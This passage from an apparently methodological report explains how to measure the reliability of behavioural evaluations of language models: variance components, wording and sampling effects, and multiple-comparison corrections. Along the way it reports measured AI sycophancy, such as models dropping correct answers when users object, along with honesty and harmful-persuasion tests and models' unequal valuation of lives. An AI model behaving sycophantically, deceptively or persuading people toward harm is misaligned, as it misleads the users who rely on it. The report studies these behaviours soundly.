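The effective number of prompts also matters when a model gives no harmful responses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many prompts without a harmful response are good evidence that a model is safe. If a model's true rate of harm is 1%, there is less than a 5% chance that 299 independent prompts all produce harmless responses. The benchmark AdvBench has 520 prompts, well above that number. But if 520 prompts came in families of ten paraphrases whose results correlated at 0.1, they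 would count as only about 274 independent prompts, and finding no harmful responses would no longer meet the 5% standard. This calculation is rough, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. Still, it shows how much the conclusion depends on Kaur's assumption that the trials are approximately independent.

### Ranking models and stating a rate

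The figures so far leave out the main effects of context and wording. These effects cancel when scores on the same prompts are compared, but not when a score is read as a level. Generalizability theory uses relative error for comparisons and absolute error for levels. In the ten-by-ten design, the relative error variance is 0.0037. Absolute error adds the main effects, 0.020/10 for contexts and 0.005/100 for wordings, which raises the variance to 0.00575. Using absolute error lowers the ratio from 0.73 to 0.010 ÷ 0.01575, or 0.63. Brennan calls the ratio with relative error the generalizability coefficient and the ratio with absolute error the index of dependability. In his essay example they are 0.74 and 0.68.

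ρ also depends on which error is chosen. Two responses by one model to the same context share the context's main effect and its particular effect on that model, so for levels ρ is 0.040 ÷ 0.215, or 0.19. The ten-by-ten design is then equivalent to about 37 independent prompts instead of 51.

*Who Gets Named* (2026) studies when language models name individual people in their answers. Four models answered 120 prompts five times each, giving 2,400 answers. Answers to the same prompt correlated at 0.258, so for comparisons between groups of prompts the 2,400 answers were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. The paper doesn't apply this correction to comparisons between models, because all four models answered the same prompts and any effect a prompt has on all of them equally cancels out. That is right for these shared effects, but a prompt can also affect one model differently from the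 others. This effect is common to that model's five answers and doesn't cancel, so comparisons between models still need a correction for it. The ρ of 0.105 in the example reflects only this effect.

Treating responses to paraphrases as independent can greatly understate the standard error of a level, such as a model's rate. With 100 paraphrases of one context, an evaluator who did this would calculate a standard error of about 4.2 points. The correct standard error for the rate over the whole universe of prompts is about 20 points.

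With several contexts, the evaluator can calculate the correct standard error without estimating any variance components. The evaluator calculates the model's rate in each context, then divides the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of contexts. In the ten-by-ten design, the ten rates would have a standard deviation of about 24 points, which gives a standard error of 7.6 points. The method works because the differences between the rates already reflect every source of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a more general version for groups of any size, called the clustered standard error. It starts from the usual formula and adds a term for each pair of questions in the same group, which is positive if both scores lie on the same side of the overall average. These terms roughly cancel if scores within a group are unrelated, leaving the usual standard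 error, but if the scores are identical, each group counts as one observation.

To compare two models, the evaluator can do the same with the difference between their rates in each context. In the example, the standard error of that difference is 8.6 points. *Ask Which, Not How Good* multiplies the standard error by 1.96 to get the minimum detectable difference, which is about 17 points in this case. With 100 paraphrases of a single context, it would be about 41 points, which is larger than the difference between most pairs of models in the example. *DiagnosticIQ* treated each rule as one observation when comparing its top models, and none of the four closest comparisons was statistically significant.

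### Fixed and randomly drawn contexts

All of these figures are calculated as if the contexts were a random sample from a larger set, but sometimes the contexts tested are the only ones of interest. A company that uses a model for ten kinds of customer request, for example, may only want to know how the model behaves in those ten. The contexts are then fixed, and anyone who repeated the evaluation would use the same ten with new wordings.

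The average effect of the ten contexts on a model is then part of what the evaluator wants to measure. The term s_mc/C moves from the error to the signal:

(0.010 + 0.020/10) ÷ (0.010 + 0.020/10 + 0.010/100 + 0.160/100) = 0.88

The data are the same as before, but the claim is now about how the models behave in these ten contexts rather than in general. Adding more wordings could therefore bring reliability arbitrarily close to 1, whereas it can never exceed 0.83 when the ten contexts are treated as a random sample. Similarly, 0.95 is the correct reliability for a hundred paraphrases if the physician is the only context of interest.

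Gleser and colleagues illustrated the distinction with two psychiatrists who rated 12 patients on six symptoms of anxiety. Patients differed in overall anxiety (variance component 0.419), but the interaction between patient and symptom was about as large (0.427). With two raters, the reliability was 0.768 for a claim about these six symptoms only and 0.657 for a claim about anxiety in general, including symptoms that were not rated. They thought the broader claim was probably of greater scientific interest, although it had more error. A claim that a model is sycophantic is similarly broad, since hardly any reader will take it to apply only to the contexts in the evaluation.

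A design can also combine fixed and random factors. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, studied human and AI raters of a Chinese exam in which students write a story and reply to an email. They treated the two task types as fixed because every version of the exam includes both, and they treated the particular stories and emails as random. Someone designing a behavioural evaluation might similarly fix a few broad types of situation and draw new contexts within each.

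Fixing everything makes the reliability meaningless. Brennan notes that if every facet is fixed, all error variances are zero by definition.

An evaluator can therefore raise the reported reliability from 0.73 to 0.88 without collecting new data, by declaring the contexts fixed. Gleser and colleagues concluded that a test has many reliabilities, one for each combination of intended interpretation and data-collection method. A reliability figure is hard to interpret unless it is reported with the contexts it covers.

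### What it takes to estimate the components

An evaluator can get the four variance components in the general formula by comparing pairs of responses. In the example, two samples of the same prompt variant have an average covariance across models of 0.040, because they share the model, model-by-context and model-by-wording effects. Two wordings of one context have a covariance of 0.030, and two prompts from different contexts have a covariance of 0.010, which is the model component. Subtracting 0.010 from 0.030 gives 0.020 for model-by-context, and subtracting 0.030 from 0.040 gives 0.010 for model-by-wording. The variance of a single response across models is 0.200, so subtracting 0.040 leaves 0.160 for sampling.

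Each step requires the right kind of pair. With only one context, the evaluator cannot measure the 0.010 separately and has to treat the whole 0.030 as differences between models, which produced the misleading 0.95. No statistical correction can fix this afterwards. If all the prompts belong to one group, even the clustered standard error is almost exactly zero, because deviations from a single group's average sum to zero.

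An evaluator who tests several contexts with only one wording in each can't separate the effects of context from those of wording. The two effects add up to 0.030, but the evaluator can't tell from the data whether more paraphrases would help.

With one sample per wording, the evaluator can estimate only the sum of the model-by-wording and sampling components, 0.170, because a peculiarity of the model on that prompt looks the same as an unlucky draw, as Stanford AIMS Lab explains. The evaluator can still predict the reliability of other designs with one sample per wording, but not how much extra samples would help. With the components in the example, ten samples per wording would raise the reliability of the ten-by-ten design from 0.73 to 0.82. If the whole 0.170 came from the model-by-wording component, the extra samples would not raise it at all.

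For this reason *Ask Which, Not How Good* repeated each measurement three times. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of maths lessons under several prompting strategies, and analysed how far the ratings were from the pupils' learning gains. Their analysis, however, cannot separate its most detailed interaction, between transcript, rating task, model and prompt, from noise. This does little harm to their main result, that the choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, because that result depends on the broader components. But sampling noise can be large. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), differences between repeated responses by one model to one prompt made up 33.7% of the variance in the number of ideas produced. Without repeats, an analysis would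 have attributed that variance to the models and prompts.

Two of each is the minimum, but estimates from so few can have large errors, as Gleser and colleagues warned. They had only two psychiatrists, and their estimate of the variance between raters was −0.014. A real variance cannot be negative, so the true value was probably close to zero. In a behavioural evaluation, the model-by-context component is the hardest to estimate well because it requires many contexts and many models. More paraphrases cannot reduce this component.

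*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study that varies the same factors that vary in use. The contexts in the pilot must also differ from each other as much as the contexts the evaluation is meant to cover. If all ten contexts in a pilot are medical, the estimated model-by-context component will probably be too small, and the formula will overestimate the reliability of an evaluation that is also supposed to cover politics and poetry.

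## How much wording and sampling move behavioural scores

In the invented example, a given wording shifts one model's score relative to the others by about 10 points, and sampling moves the score of a single response by about 40. Published figures for the effect of wording range from under 1 point to 76. Studies changed very different things about their prompts, and some report the typical shift while others report the largest. Most measured how often models answer correctly, so there is less evidence on behaviours such as sycophancy.

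### The first measurements

Sclar, Choi, Tsvetkov and Suhr showed in 2023 that a model's accuracy could differ by up to 76 points between prompts with the same meaning. Lin (2027) writes in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, that extra spaces, different punctuation or reordered worked examples can cause swings this large.

The 76 points are the gap between the best and worst formats in an extreme case, and such gaps grow as researchers try more formats. In the invented example, one model's rate in one context varies across wordings with a standard deviation of about 12 points, the square root of 0.010 + 0.005. If the rates are roughly normally distributed, the highest and lowest of ten wordings will be about 38 points apart on average, and the highest and lowest of 100 wordings about 61 points apart, even though the model is equally sensitive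 to wording in both cases. An evaluator planning a study needs the standard deviation, because a range is hard to interpret without knowing how many wordings were tried.

In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues published a large study of paraphrased instructions and called on evaluators to use many prompts instead of one. Voronov and colleagues found in the same year that no single format worked best for every model, so even a format that all evaluators agreed to use would favour some models over others.

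Similar results soon appeared outside capability tests. Lin describes how Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined reports that GPT models have human-like moral preferences, such as for saving more lives. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the preferences.

### Is the sensitivity in the model or in the scoring?

Much of this sensitivity may come from how researchers score answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, with each question presented in 12 templates. The models always produced their most likely answer, so the study measured the effect of wording with little or no sampling noise.

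Multiple-choice questions are often scored by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options, ignoring its written reply. Scored this way on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, the small open model Gemma-2 got between 25% and 90% right depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model read the written replies instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, a scoring program that recognises equivalent expressions gave model rankings as stable as those from a judge model.

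The judge also made rankings more consistent across templates, though more so on ARC-Challenge than on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. For four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond. Adding three commercial models raised the GPQA figure to 0.90, probably partly because the models then differed more in ability, which makes any ranking easier to reproduce.

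*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reported less reassuring results from tests of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models (models that anyone can download). It used questions from eight benchmarks, paraphrasing them or adding typos, stray characters or personas. In checks by a judge model and human annotators, 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the information needed to answer them. Differences between versions of the same question, rather than between questions, accounted for about half of the variance in right and wrong answers in most open-weight models and over 25% in the two commercial ones.

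The table shows how far accuracy fell under the most damaging change of each kind, in points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Padding with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks | Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
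| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Hua and colleagues mainly tested paraphrases and answer formats. In *Brittlebench*, paraphrases lowered accuracy by about 1 point or less in every model except GPT-5. Most of the loss came from typos and stray characters, which Hua and colleagues did not test.

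*Brittlebench* counts every answer that changes between versions of a question, whereas Hua and colleagues looked at the average score, in which changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and right and wrong answers have a variance of 0.20, half of which comes from wording. If the effects of wording are unrelated from question to question, rewording the whole benchmark moves the average by only √(0.10 ÷ 1,000), or 1 point. In Hua and colleagues' data, average scores barely moved across 12 templates. But when human annotators checked 50 questions from each benchmark, they found that correctness changed at least once for 27% of them, and for 48% on GPQA Diamond.

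The cancellation fails when a change pushes most answers the same way, as typos do, and more questions do not help then.

The *Brittlebench* shares are also upper bounds, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge. They ran each version of a question only once, so they cannot separate the effect of wording from that of sampling. Some of the lost points may also come from how answers were scored. The models had to reply with a letter, and if stray quotation marks led a model to reply in another form, a correct answer could have counted as wrong. That might explain part of the 21.6-point drop in Llama 3.1 8B.

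*Brittlebench* reports that a single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Even a swap between two nearly equal models counts as an altered ranking, so the rank correlation with the original order is more informative. Without worked examples in the prompt, this correlation was 0.87 to 0.91 after the mildest changes, such as splitting words, but only 0.63 to 0.67 after padding with quotation marks or line breaks. Correlations that low would be a serious problem for anyone choosing between models.

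Behavioural evaluations avoid the kind of scoring that misled researchers about Gemma-2 when a judge reads the model's free-text replies, but not when a questionnaire asks the model to pick an option.

### How far repeated runs differ

Variation from sampling is the easiest to measure, because the evaluator only has to rerun the same prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this variation prediction variance and separates it from data variance, which comes from the choice of questions.

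*FIGS* tested eight current models for sycophancy in 390 scenarios. The share of conversations that failed ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rerunning the evaluation for three of the models moved their rates by 3 to 5 points and never changed their order. Chance alone would produce changes of roughly this size, since the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of up to 3.6 points with 390 independent yes/no results and a rate near 50%. The reruns used the same scenarios, so they don't measure how the rates would change with new ones.

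Reruns changed the rates more, by 4 to 11 points, on another 110 scenarios that test whether a model withholds warranted support. A smaller set of scenarios would produce larger changes even if the models were equally consistent on both sets.

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires, in Chinese and English, and repeated everything five times. The models' answers were so consistent that a classifier trained on the other runs could identify which model had produced a given run about 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. The consistency is somewhat overstated, because when a model refused or gave an unusable answer, they asked again up to four times and kept the first valid answer, which hides any switching between answering and refusing.

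Some models answered noticeably differently when given a second prompt with the same meaning. But the first prompt was run in April 2026 and the second in late June, and providers may have updated their models in between. The design can separate the effect of sampling from other effects, but it cannot separate the effect of wording from changes in the models over time.

Many studies set the temperature to 0 to remove sampling noise, but this doesn't always work. *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (2024) found that a temperature of 0 with a fixed random seed made answers less variable for many models, but did not make all models deterministic. If a study runs each wording once at temperature 0, a little of the apparent wording effect may therefore still be sampling noise.

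*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) has a better design for separating the effects of wording and sampling. It runs each question ten times in one wording with different random seeds to measure sampling variation, then in 30 prompt variants at temperature 0 to measure wording variation. If a model gives fewer than two valid answers, the study records its sampling variation as undefined, because recording zero would make a model that always refuses look perfectly stable.

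### Rewording tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy

In 2026 a small team spent five days testing whether rewording prompts changes how honest, persuasive or sycophantic models appear. The team took two base prompts from MASK, an honesty evaluation, and two from APE, which tests whether models attempt to persuade people of harmful things. It added three of its own prompts for sycophancy. The team used GPT-4o-mini to write 26 variations, ranging from typos and formatting changes to shifts in sentiment. Fourteen models of widely varying capability answered each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times.

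A variation that raised a score in one model or evaluation often lowered it or had no effect in another, and deeper changes, such as changes in sentiment, had no larger effect than typos. Still, in the sycophancy test, almost all models' scores varied more between wordings than between repeats of the original prompt. Most models leaned the same way in the honesty and persuasion tests, but the difference was less clear.

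Unlike most others, this design includes repeats, so it can separate the effects of sampling from those of wording, but it had too few repeats to do this well. For honesty and persuasion, a model's score on one variation came from only eight yes/no verdicts. At a rate of 50%, sampling alone gives such a score a standard error of about 18 points. A wording effect of 10 points, as large as the one in the invented example, would usually be too small to detect in a single model, so the lack of a pattern is weak evidence that none exists.

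One variation, presenting the situation as hypothetical, consistently made models more sycophantic, especially the less capable ones. The effect could be real, but the team tested 26 variations in three evaluations, and 78 comparisons would produce about four significant results at the 5% level even if none of the variations mattered. A hypothetical framing also arguably changes the stakes of a situation, which would make it a change of context rather than wording. The sycophancy evaluation had only three base prompts, too few to tell whether the effect would hold in other situations.

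*SyPS* (2026) compared a neutral prompt with prompts containing cues such as emotional pressure or a request for independent judgement. It then paraphrased three of the cues to test whether their effects depended on the exact wording. On one dataset, asking for independent judgement lowered the sycophancy score by 0.196 in the original wording and by an average of 0.182 in two paraphrases. On another dataset, the reductions were 0.042 and 0.029. Paraphrasing therefore changed the effect by just over 0.01 on both datasets, far less than the 19-point rise that Gupta and colleagues saw in one small model after moving a format instruction. However, two paraphrases per cue are too few to estimate a variance component, and averaging them hides how much they differ.

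The best evidence on whether to use extra runs for new wordings or for repeats comes from a different task, in which models rate the quality of journal articles. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), the open model Gemma 3 27B rated 2,780 articles with 58 similar prompts, ten times per prompt. Among prompts with the same meaning, the correlation between the model's ratings and a human expert's ranged from 0.176 to 0.279. Each rating was an average of ten repeats, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gap.

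Repeating one prompt added little because the model tended to give an article the same rating each time. Averaging over differently worded prompts worked better, and was a good strategy for all the models tested. Picking the best prompt was less reliable across models, because the prompts that worked well for Gemma were almost the opposite of those that worked well for a small ChatGPT model. In the terms of the invented example, the model-by-wording component is large and the sampling component is small. Their relative sizes may well be different in tests of sycophancy.

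### Questionnaires about values and personality

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether surveys can reveal which cultures a model's values resemble. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other leading models of the time 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. An evaluator could therefore match the same model to different countries depending on the answer format.

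In a second experiment, the models compared 600 pairs of job application letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Khan and colleagues varied the number of points on the rating scale and the role that the prompt gave the model (hiring manager, job applicant or career coach). The standard deviation of the average ratings across the three versions ranged from 0.03 to 0.09 for the rating scale and from 0.06 to 0.37 for the role. The role mattered more on five of the six cultural dimensions, but its effects were statistically significant on only three, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

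Khan and colleagues call the changes of role trivial and count their effects on ratings as evidence of instability. But a hiring manager and a job applicant want different things from a letter, so it isn't obvious that a model should rate it the same way in both roles. This report treats a role as part of the context. The study can't show whether the effects come from context, because it used only one description of each role, and another description of the same role might have produced different ratings. Sampling played little part, since the models ran at temperature 0 and Khan and colleagues averaged three runs.

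"Randomness" is a misleading word for some of these results, because they are systematic. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before it gave a rating also changed the ratings, and on three dimensions the shift was far too large to be chance. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* counts prompts as variants of one another only if they keep the task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring mode the same. By that standard, most of what Khan and colleagues changed was the measurement procedure. Averaging over several procedures would hide how much each one matters.

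Khan and colleagues' last experiment shows how much one such choice can matter. Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others when it had to choose between them. Khan and colleagues repeated this forced choice for 11 countries and also found unequal preferences. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. Testing more pairs or repeating the forced choice more times would have made the unequal preferences look more certain without revealing that they depended on the lack of a neutral option.

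Question order also affects models' answers to personality questionnaires. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave open models two standard questionnaires with the questions in 250 random orders (*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, AAAI 2026). Even in models with over 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 on a five-point scale. The temperature was 0, so nearly all of this variation comes from the order of the questions.

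A personality trait score averages about nine questions, so it would vary by only about 0.1 if the shifts in single answers were independent. But they may well not be, because the models answered the questions one at a time with their earlier answers still in the conversation, and an unusual early answer could influence all the later ones. Changing the question order in this study is therefore more like changing the context than changing the wording.

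Tosato and colleagues also had the models reason before answering. This made answers more variable in most cases, although the researchers had expected it to make them steadier. They raised the temperature to 0.6 for these tests because reasoning models perform poorly at 0, and each run used a new question order and newly sampled answers. The tests therefore cannot show whether reasoning makes models more sensitive to question order or just adds sampling noise.

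These questionnaires all measure what models report about themselves. Tosato and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about whether such reports predict what models do, so the size of these effects is only a rough guide to their size in evaluations that observe behaviour directly.

### Are larger models steadier?

Larger models' answers usually vary less, but still enough that evaluators need to test more than one wording. Tosato and colleagues found that answers varied less with question order as models grew. They note that part of the reason may be that larger models gave more extreme answers, and a model that always answers 5 out of 5 shows no variation. Propensity scores have the same problem, since a model of any size will look steady if it rarely misbehaves.

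Larger models showed no such improvement with paraphrasing. Paraphrasing significantly increased the variability of the four largest models in that comparison (50 billion parameters or more), but not that of the 19 smaller ones.

In *Brittlebench*, the average drop over all four kinds of change was 11.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.7 for the 70B version. But among the Qwen models, the 8B version lost 6.6 points and the 4B version 4.6. GPT-5 lost 5.1 points, more than the smallest Qwen model, though Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning and it might do better with more. Reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly, reducing its loss under three word-level changes from 2.8 to 2.4 points. The five-day project found no clear relationship between a model's capability and its sensitivity to rewording, except for hypothetical framing, where the relationship came largely from a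 few weak Llama models. In Shao and colleagues' questionnaires, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini were both among the steadiest models.

A model's training may matter as much as its size. *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?* (Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 1,235 opinion questions with reworded and reordered answer scales, before and after the models were trained to follow instructions. This training cut the variance of the responses by about half. Before it, some models reversed their opinion on a question when only the answer scale changed.

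## How to tell random prompt noise from a systematic effect of context

Suppose a model drops its correct answer in 43% of responses when a physician objects and in 18% when a layperson does. The gap may come from who is objecting, the evaluator's particular wording, or chance variation between responses. To tell these apart, the evaluator first repeats identical prompts to measure how much the rate varies by chance. The next step is to test whether the rate varies more than that across wordings of the same context, and whether it varies more across contexts than across wordings. A real context effect should also recur with new wordings and remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

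In this section's invented example, an evaluator tests one model in five contexts. In each context, a different kind of user objects to a correct medical answer. The evaluator writes 12 wordings of each context and samples 20 responses per wording, for a total of 60 prompt variants and 1,200 responses.

| Who objects | Answers dropped (%) |
|---|---|
| Layperson | 18 |
| Student | 23 |
| Journalist | 30 |
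| Nurse | 36 |
| Physician | 43 |
| Average | 30 |

An evaluator who tests only one model cannot separate the effect a context has on all models from its particular effect on that model. The "context effect" measured in this case is the sum of the two.

### The sampling floor

If the true rate of a behaviour is 0.3, a single yes/no response has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The average of 20 responses has a variance of 0.21 ÷ 20 = 0.0105, or a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Even if all 12 wordings of a context had the same true rate, the highest and lowest observed rates would typically be about 33 points apart. An evaluator who looked only at those two rates would mistake this noise for a large effect of wording.

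The calculation assumes the 20 samples are independent draws from one fixed rate. That assumption can fail if the provider updates the model during sampling, so it is safer to draw the samples in two batches on different days and compare the batches. The calculation also doesn't apply at temperature 0, where repeated responses are often nearly identical, so the evaluator has to rerun the prompts and measure how much the rates change.

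### Do wordings differ by more than chance?

The evaluator calculates how much the 12 rates in each context vary around that context's own average, and then averages the five variances. Suppose the result is 0.012. Each context contributes 11 degrees of freedom (12 rates minus the one average calculated from them), or 55 in total. The test statistic is:

chi-square = 55 × 0.012 ÷ 0.0105 = 62.9

If sampling were the only source of variation, this statistic would average 55 and would reach 62.9 or more about 22% of the time (p ≈ 0.22). Sampling alone could therefore easily produce the observed differences between wordings.

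The floor of 0.0105 is slightly too high, because the five contexts have different rates p, and p(1 − p) is smaller on average when rates are spread out. Using each context's own rate lowers the floor to 0.0101 and raises chi-square to 65.3 (p-value ≈ 0.16). The conclusion is the same here, but the correction matters more when some contexts have rates near 0 or 1.

Wording may still have an effect despite the p-value of 0.22. The best estimate of the wording component is 0.012 − 0.0105 = 0.0015, which corresponds to a typical shift of about 4 points in the rate. The 95% interval runs from 0 to about 0.0076, so the typical shift could be up to about 9 points. This test would miss a typical shift of 5 points about two times in three, but it would almost certainly have detected one of 12 points, which is how much wording moves one model's rate in the earlier example.

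The evaluator should therefore keep wording in the analysis even after a non-significant result. The next step uses the observed variance of 0.012, which includes any wording effects, rather than the sampling floor of 0.0105.

### Do contexts differ by more than their wordings?

Each context's rate is an average over 12 wordings. If context had no effect, the five rates would still have an expected variance of 0.012 ÷ 12 = 0.0010, because each context has its own wordings and samples. The variance of the five rates in the table is 0.010. The ratio of observed to expected variance is F = 10, with 4 degrees of freedom for the contexts and 55 for the wordings. A ratio at least this large would occur by chance about four times in a million.

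Of the observed variance of 0.010, 0.001 is noise. Subtracting it leaves 0.009 for the context component, a typical effect of 9.5 points. This estimate is rough because it comes from only five contexts. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same correction when estimating how much models differ.

Comparing the contexts as five groups of 240 independent responses ignores the differences between wordings. The expected variance of the rates would then be 0.21 ÷ 240, or 0.0009, which is close to the correct 0.0010 only because the wording effects in this case are small.

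Suppose instead that wording shifts the rate by 12 points, as in the earlier example, and that context has no effect. The rates of the 60 wordings would then have a variance of 0.0105 + 0.015 = 0.0255, and the context averages would have a variance of 0.0021 just because each context has different wordings. A significance test that treats all 1,200 responses as independent would use an expected variance of 0.0009, so it would report a significant context effect about 42% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. More samples per wording would raise this false alarm rate, to about 96% at 200 samples, because the test would measure the 60 wordings more precisely but still count the differences between them as effects of context.

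The F test avoids this problem by treating each wording as one observation. It still assumes that the 12 wordings are a fair sample of the ways to word a context. If they are all light edits of one sentence, their scores will vary too little and F will be too large.

The version above also assumes that each context has its own wordings. If the evaluator reuses the same 12 templates in every context, a template that raises the rate everywhere doesn't affect the comparison between contexts. The evaluator should subtract each template's average effect, then judge the differences between contexts against the remaining variation, which has 44 degrees of freedom instead of 55.

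Either version requires at least two wordings per context, since the evaluator cannot otherwise tell wording and context apart.

### Does the pattern recur with fresh wordings?

A model's profile is its list of rates across contexts, such as the five figures in the table. If the contexts cause the differences, the profile should stay much the same when the evaluator replaces every wording. To test this, the evaluator splits each context's wordings in half, calculates a profile from each half and correlates the two profiles.

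Noise in both halves keeps the expected correlation below 1 even when the profile is perfectly stable. With six wordings per context, the variance of a half-profile is 0.009 + 0.012/6 = 0.011, and the two halves share only the 0.009. The expected correlation is therefore 0.009 ÷ 0.011, or 0.82.

Whether 0.82 is high or low depends on the noise ceiling, which is the correlation that would result from running the same six wordings twice, with only sampling noise differing between the runs. Sampling contributes 0.0105/6 = 0.00175 to the variance of 0.011, so the ceiling is 0.00925 ÷ 0.011, or 0.84. The expected 0.82 is 97% of that, so nearly all of the repeatable pattern carries over to different wordings. Dividing by the ceiling applies Spearman's correction for measurement error. If the two profiles have different amounts of noise, the ceiling is the square root of the product of their reliabilities.

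A correlation far below the ceiling would show that the profile depends on particular wordings. A study might use one wording per context, with 20 samples each, and have wording effects of 12 points and no context effects. Running the same prompts again would give a correlation of about 0.015 ÷ 0.0255, or 0.59, and the evaluator might conclude that the model reacts consistently to the contexts. With new wordings, the expected correlation would be 0.

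Splitting one set of wordings in half adds little to the F test, because both use the same data. Correcting the split-half correlation of 0.82 to full length with the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.90, the same value as 1 − 1/F. The recurrence test is more informative when another person or model writes the second set, because one author's habits often affect all of their wordings in ways the F test cannot detect.

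The split-half check also requires many contexts. With five, a true correlation of 0.82 could easily be estimated as anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.99. With 30, the range would be roughly 0.65 to 0.91. Averaging over many random splits keeps the result from depending on one particular split, but it doesn't make up for having too few contexts.

Another way to get fresh wordings is to make the same change in many different scenarios. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started from moral dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a rule, such as "Do not kill". They made the benefits of breaking the rule explicit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. They collected 60 responses to each version of a dilemma, using three forms of the question, both orders of the two actions and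 ten repeats of each combination. They averaged these responses before comparing a dilemma with its altered version, which removes much of the noise from question format and sampling.

Most of the changes made the 22 models 5 to 15 points more likely to choose the action that breaks the rule. Each altered description had only one wording, so the result for a single dilemma could be a quirk of that wording. But the average for family members covers 178 dilemmas and the average for explicit benefits covers 269, and quirks in so many separate sentences are unlikely to all push in the same direction. The method can measure the average effect of a type of change, but it can't show which individual dilemmas are sensitive to it.

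### Correcting for the number of comparisons

A significant F-test shows that some contexts differ, but not which ones. Five contexts form ten pairs, and at the usual 5% level, the test for each pair has a 5% chance of a false positive if the two contexts don't differ.

In the invented case, the difference between two contexts has a standard error of √(2 × 0.0010), or 4.5 points. Without a correction, any difference above about 9.0 points is significant, and six of the ten pairs exceed that. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of one or more false alarms below 5%. With ten comparisons, a pair needs p < 0.005, or a difference of about 13.1 points, and only three pairs reach it. The three pairs that are no longer significant are layperson and journalist (12 points apart), student and nurse (13 points), and journalist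 and physician (13 points).

The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.005, the second with 0.010 and so on up to 0.05 for the tenth. The largest p-value that falls below its threshold counts as significant, along with all smaller ones. The sixth-smallest p-value, for the 12-point difference, is about 0.010, which is below the sixth threshold of 0.030, so all six pairs remain significant. The other four pairs have p-values above 0.1 and are not significant.

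Bonferroni suits a study in which even one false claim would have serious consequences, such as a claim that a model is safe in one context and unsafe in another. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for searching hundreds of combinations for patterns worth testing again. With either method, the evaluator must count every comparison made, including those involving contexts and behaviours left out of the published results.

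### The claim that models have stable utilities

The largest test of context effects so far responds to a well-known claim about models' values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They presented each pair in both orders and usually drew ten responses per prompt. They then fitted a model in which every outcome has a utility that varies from choice to choice around a mean μ, with a standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is:

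P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in utility into a probability. These utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Fewer than 1% of the largest models' preferences were circular, meaning that a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. They also calculated exchange rates between outcomes and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

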